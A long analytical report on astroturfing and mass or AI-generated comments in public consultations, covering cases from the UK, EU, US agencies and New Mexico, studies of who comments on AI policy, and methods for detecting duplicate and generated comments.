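A British case that came to light in October 2026 resembles the one in Washington. In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on banning tobacco sales to younger generations and restricting vapes. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained details of the responses through a freedom of information request and published their findings in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The department received 118,756 responses and identified 90,835 of them as coming from bots, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

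All but two of the flagged responses answered exactly three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media. None contained any free text. The Guardian attributed the responses to AI bots, and the University of Bath's announcement, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), called them "bot-generated". A program doesn't need AI that writes text to tick the same boxes 90,000 times, and without any text to examine, there is no way to show that such AI was used.

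Maani and Gilmore could not identify who sent the responses or check DHSC's classification. Still, the pattern is hard to explain as the work of many real people, who would usually differ in how many questions they answered and would sometimes add a remark. DHSC excluded the flagged responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The UK government's official summary, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, reported nearly 28,000 responses, which matches the 27,921 left after the exclusions. If officials had counted every response, about three-quarters would have opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes.

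A campaign in the United States in July 2026 left investigators more to study. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had proposed that transgender gun buyers list their sex assigned at birth on the purchase form, even if their identity documents differ. For two months, most comments opposed the proposal. The share supporting it was 5.1% on 20 July but rose to 54% within 72 hours. The news site Assigned Media investigated the surge in an article that The Advocate also ran, as *Trump's proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters*.

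Kate Gray, a cybersecurity engineer, had noticed that the new comments all had the same structure. Each began with a phrase of support such as "I applaud", followed by one or two adjectives, a synonym for "policy" and often a closing phrase. Assigned Media wrote a 60-line program to find this pattern, and it matched 2,072 comments. The reporters judged 96% of the supportive comments suspicious, and the matches made up nearly all of that group. They read the remaining comments by hand to work out the percentages.

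The phrase counts are the best clue to how the sender worked. Each opening appeared between 145 and 150 times and each closing phrase between 343 and 347 times, which implies about 14 openings and six endings. Counts this even suggest that a program went through the list in order, rather than choosing at random as in Assigned Media's comparison to rolling dice. Random choice among 14 openings would typically have produced counts about a dozen above or below the average, but these were within two or three of it.

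This points strongly to automation but does not prove that the names were false. A campaign website could have given real supporters each wording in turn, which they then sent. The names look suspicious because many of the more unusual ones turned up mainly on obituary pages, as the deceased or a relative. Others matched living people, including a Texas bank executive and a US Space Force employee. Assigned Media had contacted some of them but had no replies to report when it published. ATF did not respond to its questions, and nobody has traced the sender.

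By July 2026, any campaign could have had a language model write 2,072 different letters for a few dollars. This one instead swapped phrases, much as the 2017 net neutrality campaigns did, and a short program detected it. Careless campaigns are the easiest to find, so visible cases like this one may poorly represent how campaigns now work.

### Philip Morris and the EU tobacco consultation

The strongest evidence of AI use comes from a case where the sponsor openly supplied the software. In 2026 the European Commission invited comments on its plans to revise EU tobacco law, including rules on vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. It received more than 80,000 responses, whereas 97% of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch news organisations NOS and Pointer investigated.

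Philip Morris International put up posters in tobacco shops with a QR code and the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice". According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026), the code led to a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person text for the user to send to the Commission. The company also advertised the tool by email and on the website of IQOS, its heated tobacco brand.

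The journalists ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified around 22,500 of them (35%) as AI-written, including 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands, Torbidoni reported in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*. A detector can be wrong about an individual text, and some people probably used their own chatbots. But the journalists linked most of the AI-written responses to the company's tool, and the company does not deny that the tool used AI.

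Whether the views belonged to the people who sent them remains in dispute. The users scanned the code themselves and chose to submit the text, so the case does not involve stolen names. But the tool steered them. Only one of the eleven "important aspects" it let them choose from supported stricter rules, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). In at least 50 cases, the tool added an argument against regulation that the user had not selected. The committee, a French campaign group, also reported that the company's name appeared only in small print.

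Philip Morris denied steering anyone. It said that it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable, and that users could edit or delete anything before sending. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they disliked. The company had announced the platform publicly, which weakens the charge that it ran a secret campaign. The 50 added arguments are harder to reconcile with its claim that users kept full control, because a user in a tobacco shop who accepts a fluent draft may never notice an extra sentence.

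Such a tool could produce the kind of comment an agency wants from a member of the public if it used open questions and recorded the answers. For example, a smoker who switched to vaping and went back to cigarettes when her flavour disappeared has first-hand evidence about a flavour ban. Multiple-choice questions would have reduced her account to a ticked box marked "flavours", and the model would have written the rest from the sponsor's list.

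In June 2026 the Dutch MP Synhaeve (2026) said in *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* that British American Tobacco was using a similar tool. The Commission said it was very concerned and would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses, but did not say how. In August the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris because its campaign had broken the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. A company in an industry without such a ban, including one opposing an AI rule, would not have faced that penalty.

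### Inflated totals on Regulations.gov

A docket can also appear to hold hundreds of thousands of comments that nobody sent. Exploiting the flaw in the Regulations.gov form, mentioned earlier, required no false names or generated text. The form had a field for the number of people an attachment represented, since an organisation might upload thousands of its members' letters in one file, but nothing checked the number against the file.

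The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants that would, among other things, give political appointees more say over which research receives funding. When the comment period closed on 13 July 2026, the site showed 496,769 comments, but just over 50,000 were public, the American Institute of Physics reported. Journalists assumed that OMB had yet to post the other 90%. In Present of Coding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (July 2026), Marcum and Haddad compared the dates on which OMB received and posted comments and saw no sign of a backlog that large. They ran their test, which took another docket's count from 310 to over a million, to explain the OMB number.

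Later figures supported them. By October OMB had posted 164,654 comments, about 332,000 fewer than the site's total. A single entry in the form could account for the gap, though nobody has shown who typed it or why. About 95% of the comments public in July opposed the rule, according to an analysis by the news site STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina that AIP cited. The inflated total therefore made the opposition look larger, but genuine interest was already exceptional. Marcum and Paine point out that comments on federal rules rarely reach six figures.

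Marcum and Haddad then checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most of them, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. The largest gap was for a maintenance order for one model of Airbus Canada aircraft, a type of document that usually attracts a handful of comments. It showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule on paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated these totals, but could think of no other explanation.

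GSA removed the question on 4 September. On 10 September it changed the count's description to say that it covers submissions received, "including unpublished" ones. GSA did not announce why. Marcum and Haddad worked out the dates from archived copies of the site's code, and they do not know whether their article prompted the change. The old totals remain, so anyone comparing the size of dockets over time can still mistake a single typed number for many commenters.

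A reader who replied to their July article doubted that removing the field was the best remedy. The reader had checked every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations. Established organisations have reputations to protect with the agencies they lobby. The reader argued that without the field, these organisations will tell each supporter to file separately, and officials will have to find the substantive comments among many more copies. The reader would have kept bulk uploads for organisations that give a tax number. Bulk uploads could matter more than an accurate total to someone whose comment contains a fact no one else has supplied, because staff can set aside one file of 50,000 identical letters much faster than 50,000 separate submissions.

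### The cases by kind

The table sorts the cases by what the evidence supports. The "Generated" column leaves out bots that tick boxes or swap phrases.

| Case | Size | Mass | Generated | Falsely attributed | Miscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, broadband campaign, 2017 | 8.5 million comments | Yes | No | Yes, mostly real people's names | No |
| FCC, student, 2017 | 7.7 million comments | Yes | No | Yes, invented names | No |
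| UK vapes consultation, 2023 | 90,835 flagged responses | Yes | No sign of it | Unknown | No, officials excluded them |
| South Coast, 2025 | More than 20,000 emails | Yes | Alleged; CiviClick denies it | Three people denied writing | No |
| Bay Area, reported 2026 | Dozens of emails | Yes | Alleged | Ten people denied writing | No |
| Washington State, 2026 | 37,824 repeated names, by one side's count | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, in some entries | Yes, through repeated entries |
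| EU tobacco consultation, 2026 | About 22,500 responses | Yes | Yes | No sign of it, but the tool added arguments | No |
| ATF gun form, 2026 | 2,072 comments | Yes | No, phrase-swapping | Likely but unproved | No |
| OMB grants rule, 2026 | About 332,000 too many in the total | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |

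## Who comments on AI policy, and what signs of astroturfing there are

Nobody has publicly proved a large fake-comment campaign in a proceeding on AI policy itself. The nearest case, which New Mexico's attorney general is still investigating, concerns an air permit for a data centre in the state. The lack of proof is only weak evidence against astroturfing (sponsored campaigns that pose as spontaneous public opinion), because most researchers who study comments on AI accept the names on them and look only at the content.

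### Who supplies evidence on federal AI dockets

Tran and colleagues have made the fullest study of these comments. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", got 208 results, and narrowed them to the 40 dockets described earlier. They filed freedom of information requests for comments that agencies had not published, and collected 13,698 comments in total.

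Most of the comments Tran and colleagues collected probably came from one proceeding, the White House's request for information (RFI) on its AI Action Plan. They downloaded comments from the website that hosts the RFI's 10,068 published responses. If they took all of these, the RFI accounts for nearly three-quarters of their collection, and the other 39 dockets average about 93 comments each.

They then set aside 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, including 8,327 from individuals. The researchers did not know who sent the other 2,125, most of which were entries in a web form with a median length of 113 words. They also dropped images, spreadsheets, supplementary attachments and near-duplicate letters. That left 2,664 comments, which came from only 26 dockets according to their statistical tables.

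The researchers used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations from these comments. In a test against citations that people had marked by hand, it found 90% of the sentences containing a citation and 82% of the links. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. Websites made up more than half of the total. Because longer comments contain more citations, the researchers used a regression to compare groups at the same comment length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations.

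| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

The differences among the top four groups were not statistically significant. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. If so, the low figure for businesses understates the evidence that industry as a whole supplies.

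The study partly tested for "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can check. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that comments alone achieve this. Businesses cited less than most other groups and were not reliably more likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, 5% of the commenters in that analysis, made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

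Businesses did stand out in how often they cited preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities. The researchers treat this as a lead for further study because it rests on 117 business citations.

Counting citations measures how well a comment documents its claims, but agencies need more than documentation. A company that reports how often its own hiring software rejects qualified applicants gives officials information that nobody else has, even if it cites nothing. Although the study shows that businesses document their claims less, their comments may still be more informative. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the evidence influenced officials, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

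### What a two-page minimum throws away

The two-page cut-off is a form of triage, the use of software to decide which comments get attention. It removed 76% of the comments before their content was analysed. The researchers adopted the cut-off because Costa, Desmarais and Hird's 2019 study of comments on EPA emission standards suggested that short comments rarely contain anything substantive.

The rule makes sense for a study of citations, since few people cite research in 113 words, but it would be a poor rule for an agency. The night nurse can report the locked record in two sentences, and the cut-off would discard them. If 1% of the 8,327 short comments from individuals contained a fact like this, it would have discarded about 83 of them. Tran and colleagues do not estimate the real share.

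Length has also become a less reliable sign of effort. Before chatbots, someone who sent three pages had usually spent an evening writing them. Now a campaign or an individual commenter can have a language model turn one sentence into three pages without adding any facts. An agency that filtered out short comments would keep the padded letters and lose brief ones that people wrote in their own words.

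### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Consultations on AI are often much smaller than the Action Plan's. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of them, all from countries that publish the comments they receive. This requirement ruled out Canada.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models whose weights anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
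| Open for comment | June to August 2023 | February to March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Comments | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies or private sector | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Charities and civil society | 65 | 17 | 3 |

The Colombian figures are not fully comparable because the government's form asked people about their own background and sector, which made it hard to tell who spoke for an organisation.

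The totals probably reflect how well each government advertised its consultation more than how much people cared about AI. Colombia allowed just over a week and did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. Australia, which has the smallest population of the three, allowed two months, published background material and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Its consultation also overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to comment.

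They conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. The evidence is strong for Colombia, which published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, and no changes were marked as coming from the public. The ministry told them that its staff had carefully analysed and used the comments. The US report on open models acknowledged the consultation but did not show how comments had shaped its conclusions.

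The verdict seems harsh on Australia. In its interim response, the government linked requests for specialist oversight to a temporary expert group it set up. It also answered suggestions in particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual.

Aaronson and Moreno sorted commenters by how they described themselves and did not test whether they were real. In the US consultation, 81 of the 241 individuals gave no name, and these anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. Anonymous comments don't impersonate anyone, but a reader cannot tell whether 81 of them came from 81 people or from one. Small consultations are also easy to flood with generated comments. The 1,001 comments that Weiss generated for under $100 in 2019 would have outnumbered all the comments in the US consultation by three to one.

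### The White House AI Action Plan

The Action Plan RFI ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025 and asked what the government should do to keep the United States dominant in AI. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reported an initial count of 8,755 comments, and the government later published 10,068. When the White House (2025) released the comments, it described their "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

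That volume did not come from a single known organiser. Groups openly submitted some contributions, including one from 400 entertainment figures. Some individuals may have used letters supplied by campaigns, but it is impossible to tell from the published file how many did. NITRD, the federal office that hosts the responses, says staff removed duplicate and off-topic submissions before posting the rest, but not how many. A campaign's 5,000 identical letters might therefore appear as one, but if a language model had reworded each letter, all 5,000 could remain in the file and look like the views of 5,000 separate people.

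*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) examined whose concerns ended up in the plan, using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Individuals worried most about what AI would do to people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The published plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

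This makes individuals' letters look less influential, whoever wrote them, but it does not show that companies' comments shaped the plan. In the RFI, the government had already asked for ways to strengthen American AI and avoid burdensome requirements on private companies, so the plan might have resembled industry's submissions even if nobody had read them.

### Creators' letters on copyright

The best direct evidence of a form letter on AI policy is a pair of nearly identical comments in Tran and colleagues' appendix, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small animation business. Each writer claims to be "an everyday American" who has worked hard for years and made a decent living "until recently". Both object, in almost the same words, to OpenAI and Google asking for special exceptions in copyright law.

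The letters appear to follow a template that lets each sender describe their own job. Tran and colleagues do not name the organiser or the docket, but the complaint about a "recent demand" from the two companies suggests the docket was the Action Plan RFI, to which both had submitted comments. The letters show no signs of false names and look like an ordinary mass comment campaign.

Tran and colleagues excluded comments like these because they were studying evidence, and repeating an argument adds none. They treated two comments as near-duplicates if their text was more than 90% similar. But the text that differs is the sender's own contribution. If the business owner had added that three clients had replaced her studio with AI-generated animation, the software could still have matched her letter to the artist's and excluded it, along with its only new fact.

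The researchers checked 47 pairs of near-duplicates by hand, which is few for a collection of this size. The small number is weak evidence that form letters are rare in AI policy, though, because the length filter appears to have run first and would have removed a one-page form letter before anyone looked for copies.

Creators could also comment on the Copyright Office's AI inquiry, which opened in August 2023 and, according to the office, received more than 10,000 comments. Most of these must be missing from Tran and colleagues' collection, which is far too small to hold them alongside the Action Plan responses. It is unclear how many of the inquiry's comments came from letter-writing campaigns or whether any carried false names.

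### State rules and federal pre-emption

State rules on automated decisions can impose direct costs on companies, which gives them reason to organise. In October 2026 Colorado's Department of Law published interim draft rules for two new laws, one on automated tools in important decisions about people and one on chatbots. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses. The Chamber had already commented in September, and Crenshaw acknowledged that the new draft made constructive changes in response to that round of comments.

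One of Crenshaw's remaining objections was to the presumption that an automated tool has influenced a decision whenever the decision matches its output. He argued that a trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion independently. He wanted the department to consider instead whether the reviewer understood the subject, examined other information and could reject the tool's result. He also asked that companies have at least a year to comply after the final rules are published.

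This is organised industry pressure, but the sponsor signed it and officials can judge the argument. Copies from supposed citizens would not make the argument stronger. Groups with good lawyers may still use astroturfing, as the broadband companies did in 2017 when they paid for 8.5 million comments. It is an open question whether campaigns have used form letters or false names on Colorado's rules, or on California's rules on automated decisions.

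Much of the argument over federal pre-emption, which would override state AI laws, takes place in Congress, which has no public comment docket. Pre-emption was also a core theme in organisations' responses to the Action Plan, according to Just Security, alongside energy, export controls and copyright. When many organisations ask for the same thing, they may have coordinated, but they may also share an interest in facing one set of rules.

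Advocacy groups also coordinate openly. In August 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) explained why the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined others in asking the Federal Trade Commission to withdraw a proposed policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The foundation objected that the government should not be the judge of truth. As with the Chamber's letter, anyone reading the docket can see who was behind the comment.

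### The data-centre permit in New Mexico

The strongest evidence of false names in a dispute connected to AI comes from Project Jupiter, a data centre planned for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its developer applied for a state air quality permit to power the site with natural gas fuel cells. Because this is an environmental proceeding, the case is evidence of how people act in disputes over AI infrastructure and only indirect evidence of how they might act over an AI rule.

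In the summer of 2026, New Mexico residents found letters supporting Project Jupiter under their names on the state's comment website. KSFR's *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026) reports that the letters appeared after the project's canvassers approached residents in at least three cities. State representative Cristina Parajón said someone had used her official email address, KANW (2026) reported. Albuquerque councillor Tammy Fiebelkorn, who considers the project harmful, said someone had impersonated her to support it, according to KRWG's *NMDOJ to investigate allegations of fake Project Jupiter comments* (2026).

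The state attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened an investigation, and his office examined all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments*, reported the interim results in October:

| Group of comments | Where they came from |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 10,600 copies of one letter supporting the project | About 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment |
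| About 4,700, most of them opposing the permit | 17 internet addresses |
| 22 in the names of officials, local governments and organisations | One computer |

The evidence of false names is clearest for the 22 comments, because several of the officials told Torrez's office they had not written or authorised them. The two larger groups are harder to interpret. Many of the supportive letters matched a list of supporters linked to the project's website, which offers visitors a letter to send. Real supporters using that page would produce this pattern, but so could a company filing letters from a list. Most of the letters gave out-of-state phone numbers, which makes it less likely that they all came from local residents, though some people keep their numbers when they move.

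The opposing comments averaged about 276 per internet address. An advocacy group might have collected signed letters and uploaded them from its office, or a few people might have made up the comments. Torrez said his letter did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what they intended, but he concluded that members of the public acting on their own had not sent a "substantial share" of the total.

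There is no sign that a language model mattered here. The largest group repeated one form letter, which can be done without AI. But the number of comments could matter more than in a federal rulemaking, because the state considers whether a permit application has attracted significant public interest. Torrez asked the environment department to seek a ruling on whether the suspicious comments should count towards that interest, and to consider reopening the comment period if nobody could verify them. The department had already changed its comment website in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

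Both sides of the wider fight over data centres have reasons to call their opponents fake. SEJ's *The Data Center Industry's PR Blitz Is Backfiring* (2026) describes a front group that promoted data centres without disclosing its backer. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that in Utah, Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre, called protest organisers proxies for the Chinese government and later said he had no evidence. Richards argues that such claims make real opposition easier to dismiss. OpenAI did report suspected fake accounts linked to China in the data-centre debate (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI says suspected fake China-linked accounts tried to sway the debate*), but these were online accounts, not comments to an agency.

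### How hard anyone has looked

Torrez's office could find these patterns because it had internet addresses. Outside researchers usually have only the text, the date and whatever name the sender typed, and the studies of AI comments did not use even those to look for fraud. Tran and colleagues removed copied letters but did not test for generated text or false names. *DOCKET*, whose collection covers federal rules of every kind, states that its software does not flag comments a language model may have written. When NITRD removed duplicates from the Action Plan file, it also removed some of the evidence an investigator would want.

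Officials who hold the records can detect bot comments much better than outsiders can. The UK health department used its own data to identify bot responses to a consultation on vapes. Researchers called this the first documented large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation, according to *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026). No US federal agency has published a similar check of an AI docket.

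Some checks would not need private records. Anyone could run an AI-text detector over the 10,068 Action Plan responses, as journalists did with the EU tobacco consultation, but a high score would not distinguish a campaign from thousands of people using their own chatbots. It would be better to contact a random sample of the people named on the comments and ask whether they sent them. The South Coast air district tried this and got only five replies, so an investigator would need a much larger sample or a better way of reaching people.

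## Detecting duplicates, generated text and false names

An official who suspects a campaign can test whether comments share wording, whether a language model wrote them, and whether the people named on them sent them. A comment can pass one test and fail another. A detector would probably flag the night nurse's honest letter but pass the one a consultant wrote by hand in a surgeon's name, which only a call to the surgeon would expose. Most evidence on these tests comes from web pages, telecoms, tax and student aid, so applying it to AI policy is an inference.

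### Finding shared wording

The simplest test for duplicates compares whole comments character by character, so it misses a match if someone adds a single comma. Software that looks for near-duplicates instead cuts each comment into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few consecutive words, and compares those. The sentence "Please withdraw this rule because it will slow down emergency care" has 11 words, which make nine three-word shingles. The first three are "please withdraw this", "withdraw this rule" and "this rule because".

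The software then calculates the Jaccard similarity of two comments, which is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a second sender changes "emergency" to "urgent", two of the nine shingles change and the two sentences share the other seven. Together they contain 11 different shingles, so J is 7/11, or about 0.64. Identical texts score 1. If a language model turns the sentence into "I urge you to drop the proposal, which would delay treatment for patients in crisis", the two versions make the same point but share no shingles, so they score 0.

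Small edits lower J less for a whole letter than for a single sentence. A 200-word letter has 198 three-word shingles, and changing a word in the middle breaks three of them. One change lowers J to 0.97, four scattered changes lower it to 0.89, and 12 lower it to 0.69. A tool that treats letters as copies when J is at least 0.9 would miss a pair that differed in four scattered words. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would allow up to 11 changes.

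Checking every pair in a docket of 50,000 comments would take about 1.25 billion comparisons. MinHash, a method for estimating J quickly, avoids most of them. The software runs each shingle through a hash function, a formula that always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. For each comment, it keeps only the smallest number. If we pool the shingles from two comments, each shingle is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the comments' smallest numbers match only if both comments contain that shingle. The chance of a match is therefore J.

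The software repeats this with many hash functions and counts the matches. With 64 functions, the two sentences about emergency care should match on about 41, and the estimate of J would typically be off by about 0.06. Each comment is now represented by a list of 64 numbers. The software can group comments by sections of these lists and compare only those that match in at least one section.

MinHash finds many more copies than exact matching. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact matching marked 5.81% of 13,197 messages to a chatbot as duplicates, while MinHash marked 31.32% using three-word shingles, 64 hash functions and a similarity threshold of 0.9. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), MinHash also caught lightly paraphrased or reordered text. But in *DecomposeRL* (2026), it missed paraphrased pairs of claims even at a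 lower threshold of 0.7.

That weakness could distort research on federal comments. *DOCKET* uses MinHash to group 42.3 million comments, then uses a language model to extract claims from representative comments in each group. If a campaign has a language model word every letter differently, MinHash will probably put each letter in its own group. Counting the groups would then make one campaign look like many unrelated letters.

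Better duplicate-detection software helps only with older kinds of campaign. In *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the information systems researcher Jensen reported that his team's method, which uses the structure of the language, detected duplicates with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 85–87% for existing methods. He said generative AI "changed everything" because ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can produce 10,000 unique comments in a couple of minutes. Dooling and Febrizio had warned in a Brookings publication that opponents of a rule might send varied comments to slow an agency down.

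### Grouping by meaning

Software can also compare what comments mean. A language model converts each comment into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. *FOLD* (2026) treats this as a complement to shingle matching. *DecomposeRL* ran MinHash first and then removed any claim whose cosine similarity to an earlier one was 0.70 or more. It required 0.90 for a different purpose, so the cut-off is a matter of judgement.

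A federal team used embeddings in 2023 to help staff read more than 20,000 comments on standards for measuring race and ethnicity. According to a presentation on the National Academies website, the team downloaded new comments every day and used embeddings to separate letter-writing campaigns from unique comments. The presentation also shows a clustering method that can leave a comment outside every group. Staff should read these ungrouped comments closely, since they may contain points that nobody else has made.

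Grouping by meaning could gather 300 differently worded versions of one letter, which shingle matching would treat as 300 separate comments. Staff could then answer the argument once. But grouping cannot show that the letters came from one sponsor, because strangers often share an opinion. Letters from 300 nurses who each decide that the logging rule would slow them down will fall into the same group as 300 letters that a vendor ordered from a language model. Shared wording is good evidence of a common source because two strangers are very unlikely to write the same 200 words.

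It can also hide the detail that makes a letter useful. If a nurse adds one sentence about the locked record to three paragraphs of her association's arguments, the letter's overall meaning barely changes, and the software may group it with the others. A stricter threshold might separate her letter, but it would also separate many that add nothing.

### How detectors of generated text work

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) describes two main approaches to detecting generated text. The first is statistical. Language models tend to choose probable words, so a detector can use another model to measure how predictable a text is. Fast-DetectGPT, which the paper uses to study Reddit, compares the probability of a text with the probabilities of slightly altered versions of it. The second approach trains a classifier on examples of human and generated text to tell them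 apart. Pangram, the detector that journalists used on the EU tobacco consultation, is a classifier that splits a document into sections and scores each one.

Both approaches produce a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a text counts as generated. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more generated text through. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. La Cava and colleagues chose a statistical detector partly because classifiers trained on news articles and essays do worse on conversation.

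Current detectors can be very accurate on longer texts. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites independent evaluations from 2025 that found Pangram to be the strongest commercial detector, able to match expert human readers and to recognize AI text after paraphrasing. Pangram gave the study a grant. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that detectors are unreliable when people try to evade them or when the text differs from the detector's training data, and they advise against confident claims about any single document.

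Running a detector on text from before chatbots gives a good measure of false alarms, because people must have written almost everything it flags. The Pew Research Center did this with Open Pangram, a freely available version of the detector. Among English-language pages from January 2021, it flagged 1.09% on .com sites, 0.83% on .org, 0.57% on .edu and 0.41% on .gov. The .gov figure comes from fewer than 500 pages. Atkinson and O'Bryan likewise found almost nothing flagged in government documents from 2021.

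These results may not hold for public comments, which are often much shorter than the texts tested. La Cava and colleagues kept only texts of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 English words) because detection becomes more reliable with length. This limit cut their 38 million Reddit comments to 9 million. The form comments that Tran and colleagues set aside from federal dockets on AI had a mean length of 184 words and a median of 113, so more than half would have been too short for the Reddit study. None of these studies measured how often detectors err on public comments that short.

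Language also affects detectors' accuracy. Visokay, Pan and colleagues found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that Binoculars, a statistical detector, caught only 15% of the generated text in a test of non-English languages. Atkinson and O'Bryan also cite a 2023 paper that found detectors biased against people who write English as a second language. Newer detectors may do better, but an agency would need to check before using one on a docket where many commenters are immigrants. Jensen warned that filtering could remove legitimate comments and noted that the practice has not faced legal scrutiny.

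### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if very few of the comments are generated. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 comments and uses a detector that catches 95% of generated comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows the results for three different shares of generated comments.

| Share actually generated | Generated comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are right |
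|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14,250 | 350 | 98% |
| 10% | 4,750 | 450 | 91% |
| 1% | 475 | 495 | 49% |

If 10% of the comments are generated, the detector has 5,000 to find and 45,000 human comments it could wrongly flag. If only 1% are generated, it has 500 to find and 49,500 it could wrongly flag, so false alarms slightly outnumber correct flags even though its error rates are the same. An agency that deleted every flagged comment in the second case would discard 495 human comments to remove 475 generated ones, some of which might be sincere.

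The same detector is much better at estimating how much of a docket is generated, because the false alarms can be subtracted. The flagged rate is the share of generated comments multiplied by the detection rate, plus the share of human comments multiplied by the false-alarm rate. Rearranging this gives:

true share = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 1% case, the detector flags 970 of the 50,000 comments, or 1.94%. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate leaves 0.94 percentage points, and dividing by 94 points (95 minus 1) gives the correct share, 1%. The formula does not identify which 500 comments were generated.

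The estimate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the detector's false-alarm rate on short letters were 2%, a flagged rate of 1.94% would be consistent with no generated comments. An agency could measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector on comments of similar length and subject from its own dockets from before 2020.

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They combined two detectors and let the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site. Before 2022, the uncorrected share of pages flagged as AI text was well above their corrected estimate. Their corrected estimates for 2019 still ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across different parts of the web, higher than expected before chatbots existed, so small shares are hard to measure even with this method.

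### How much of public comment is generated?

Published measurements are few and cover very different proceedings.

| Comments tested | Detector | Flagged as generated |
|---|---|---|
| 144, in two FCC proceedings on phone networks and satellites | Pangram | 2 (1.4%) |
| 707, to the US Department of Education on student aid, 2025 | Originality.ai | 215 (30.4%) |
| About 65,000, in the EU tobacco consultation, 2026 | Pangram | About 22,500 (35%) |

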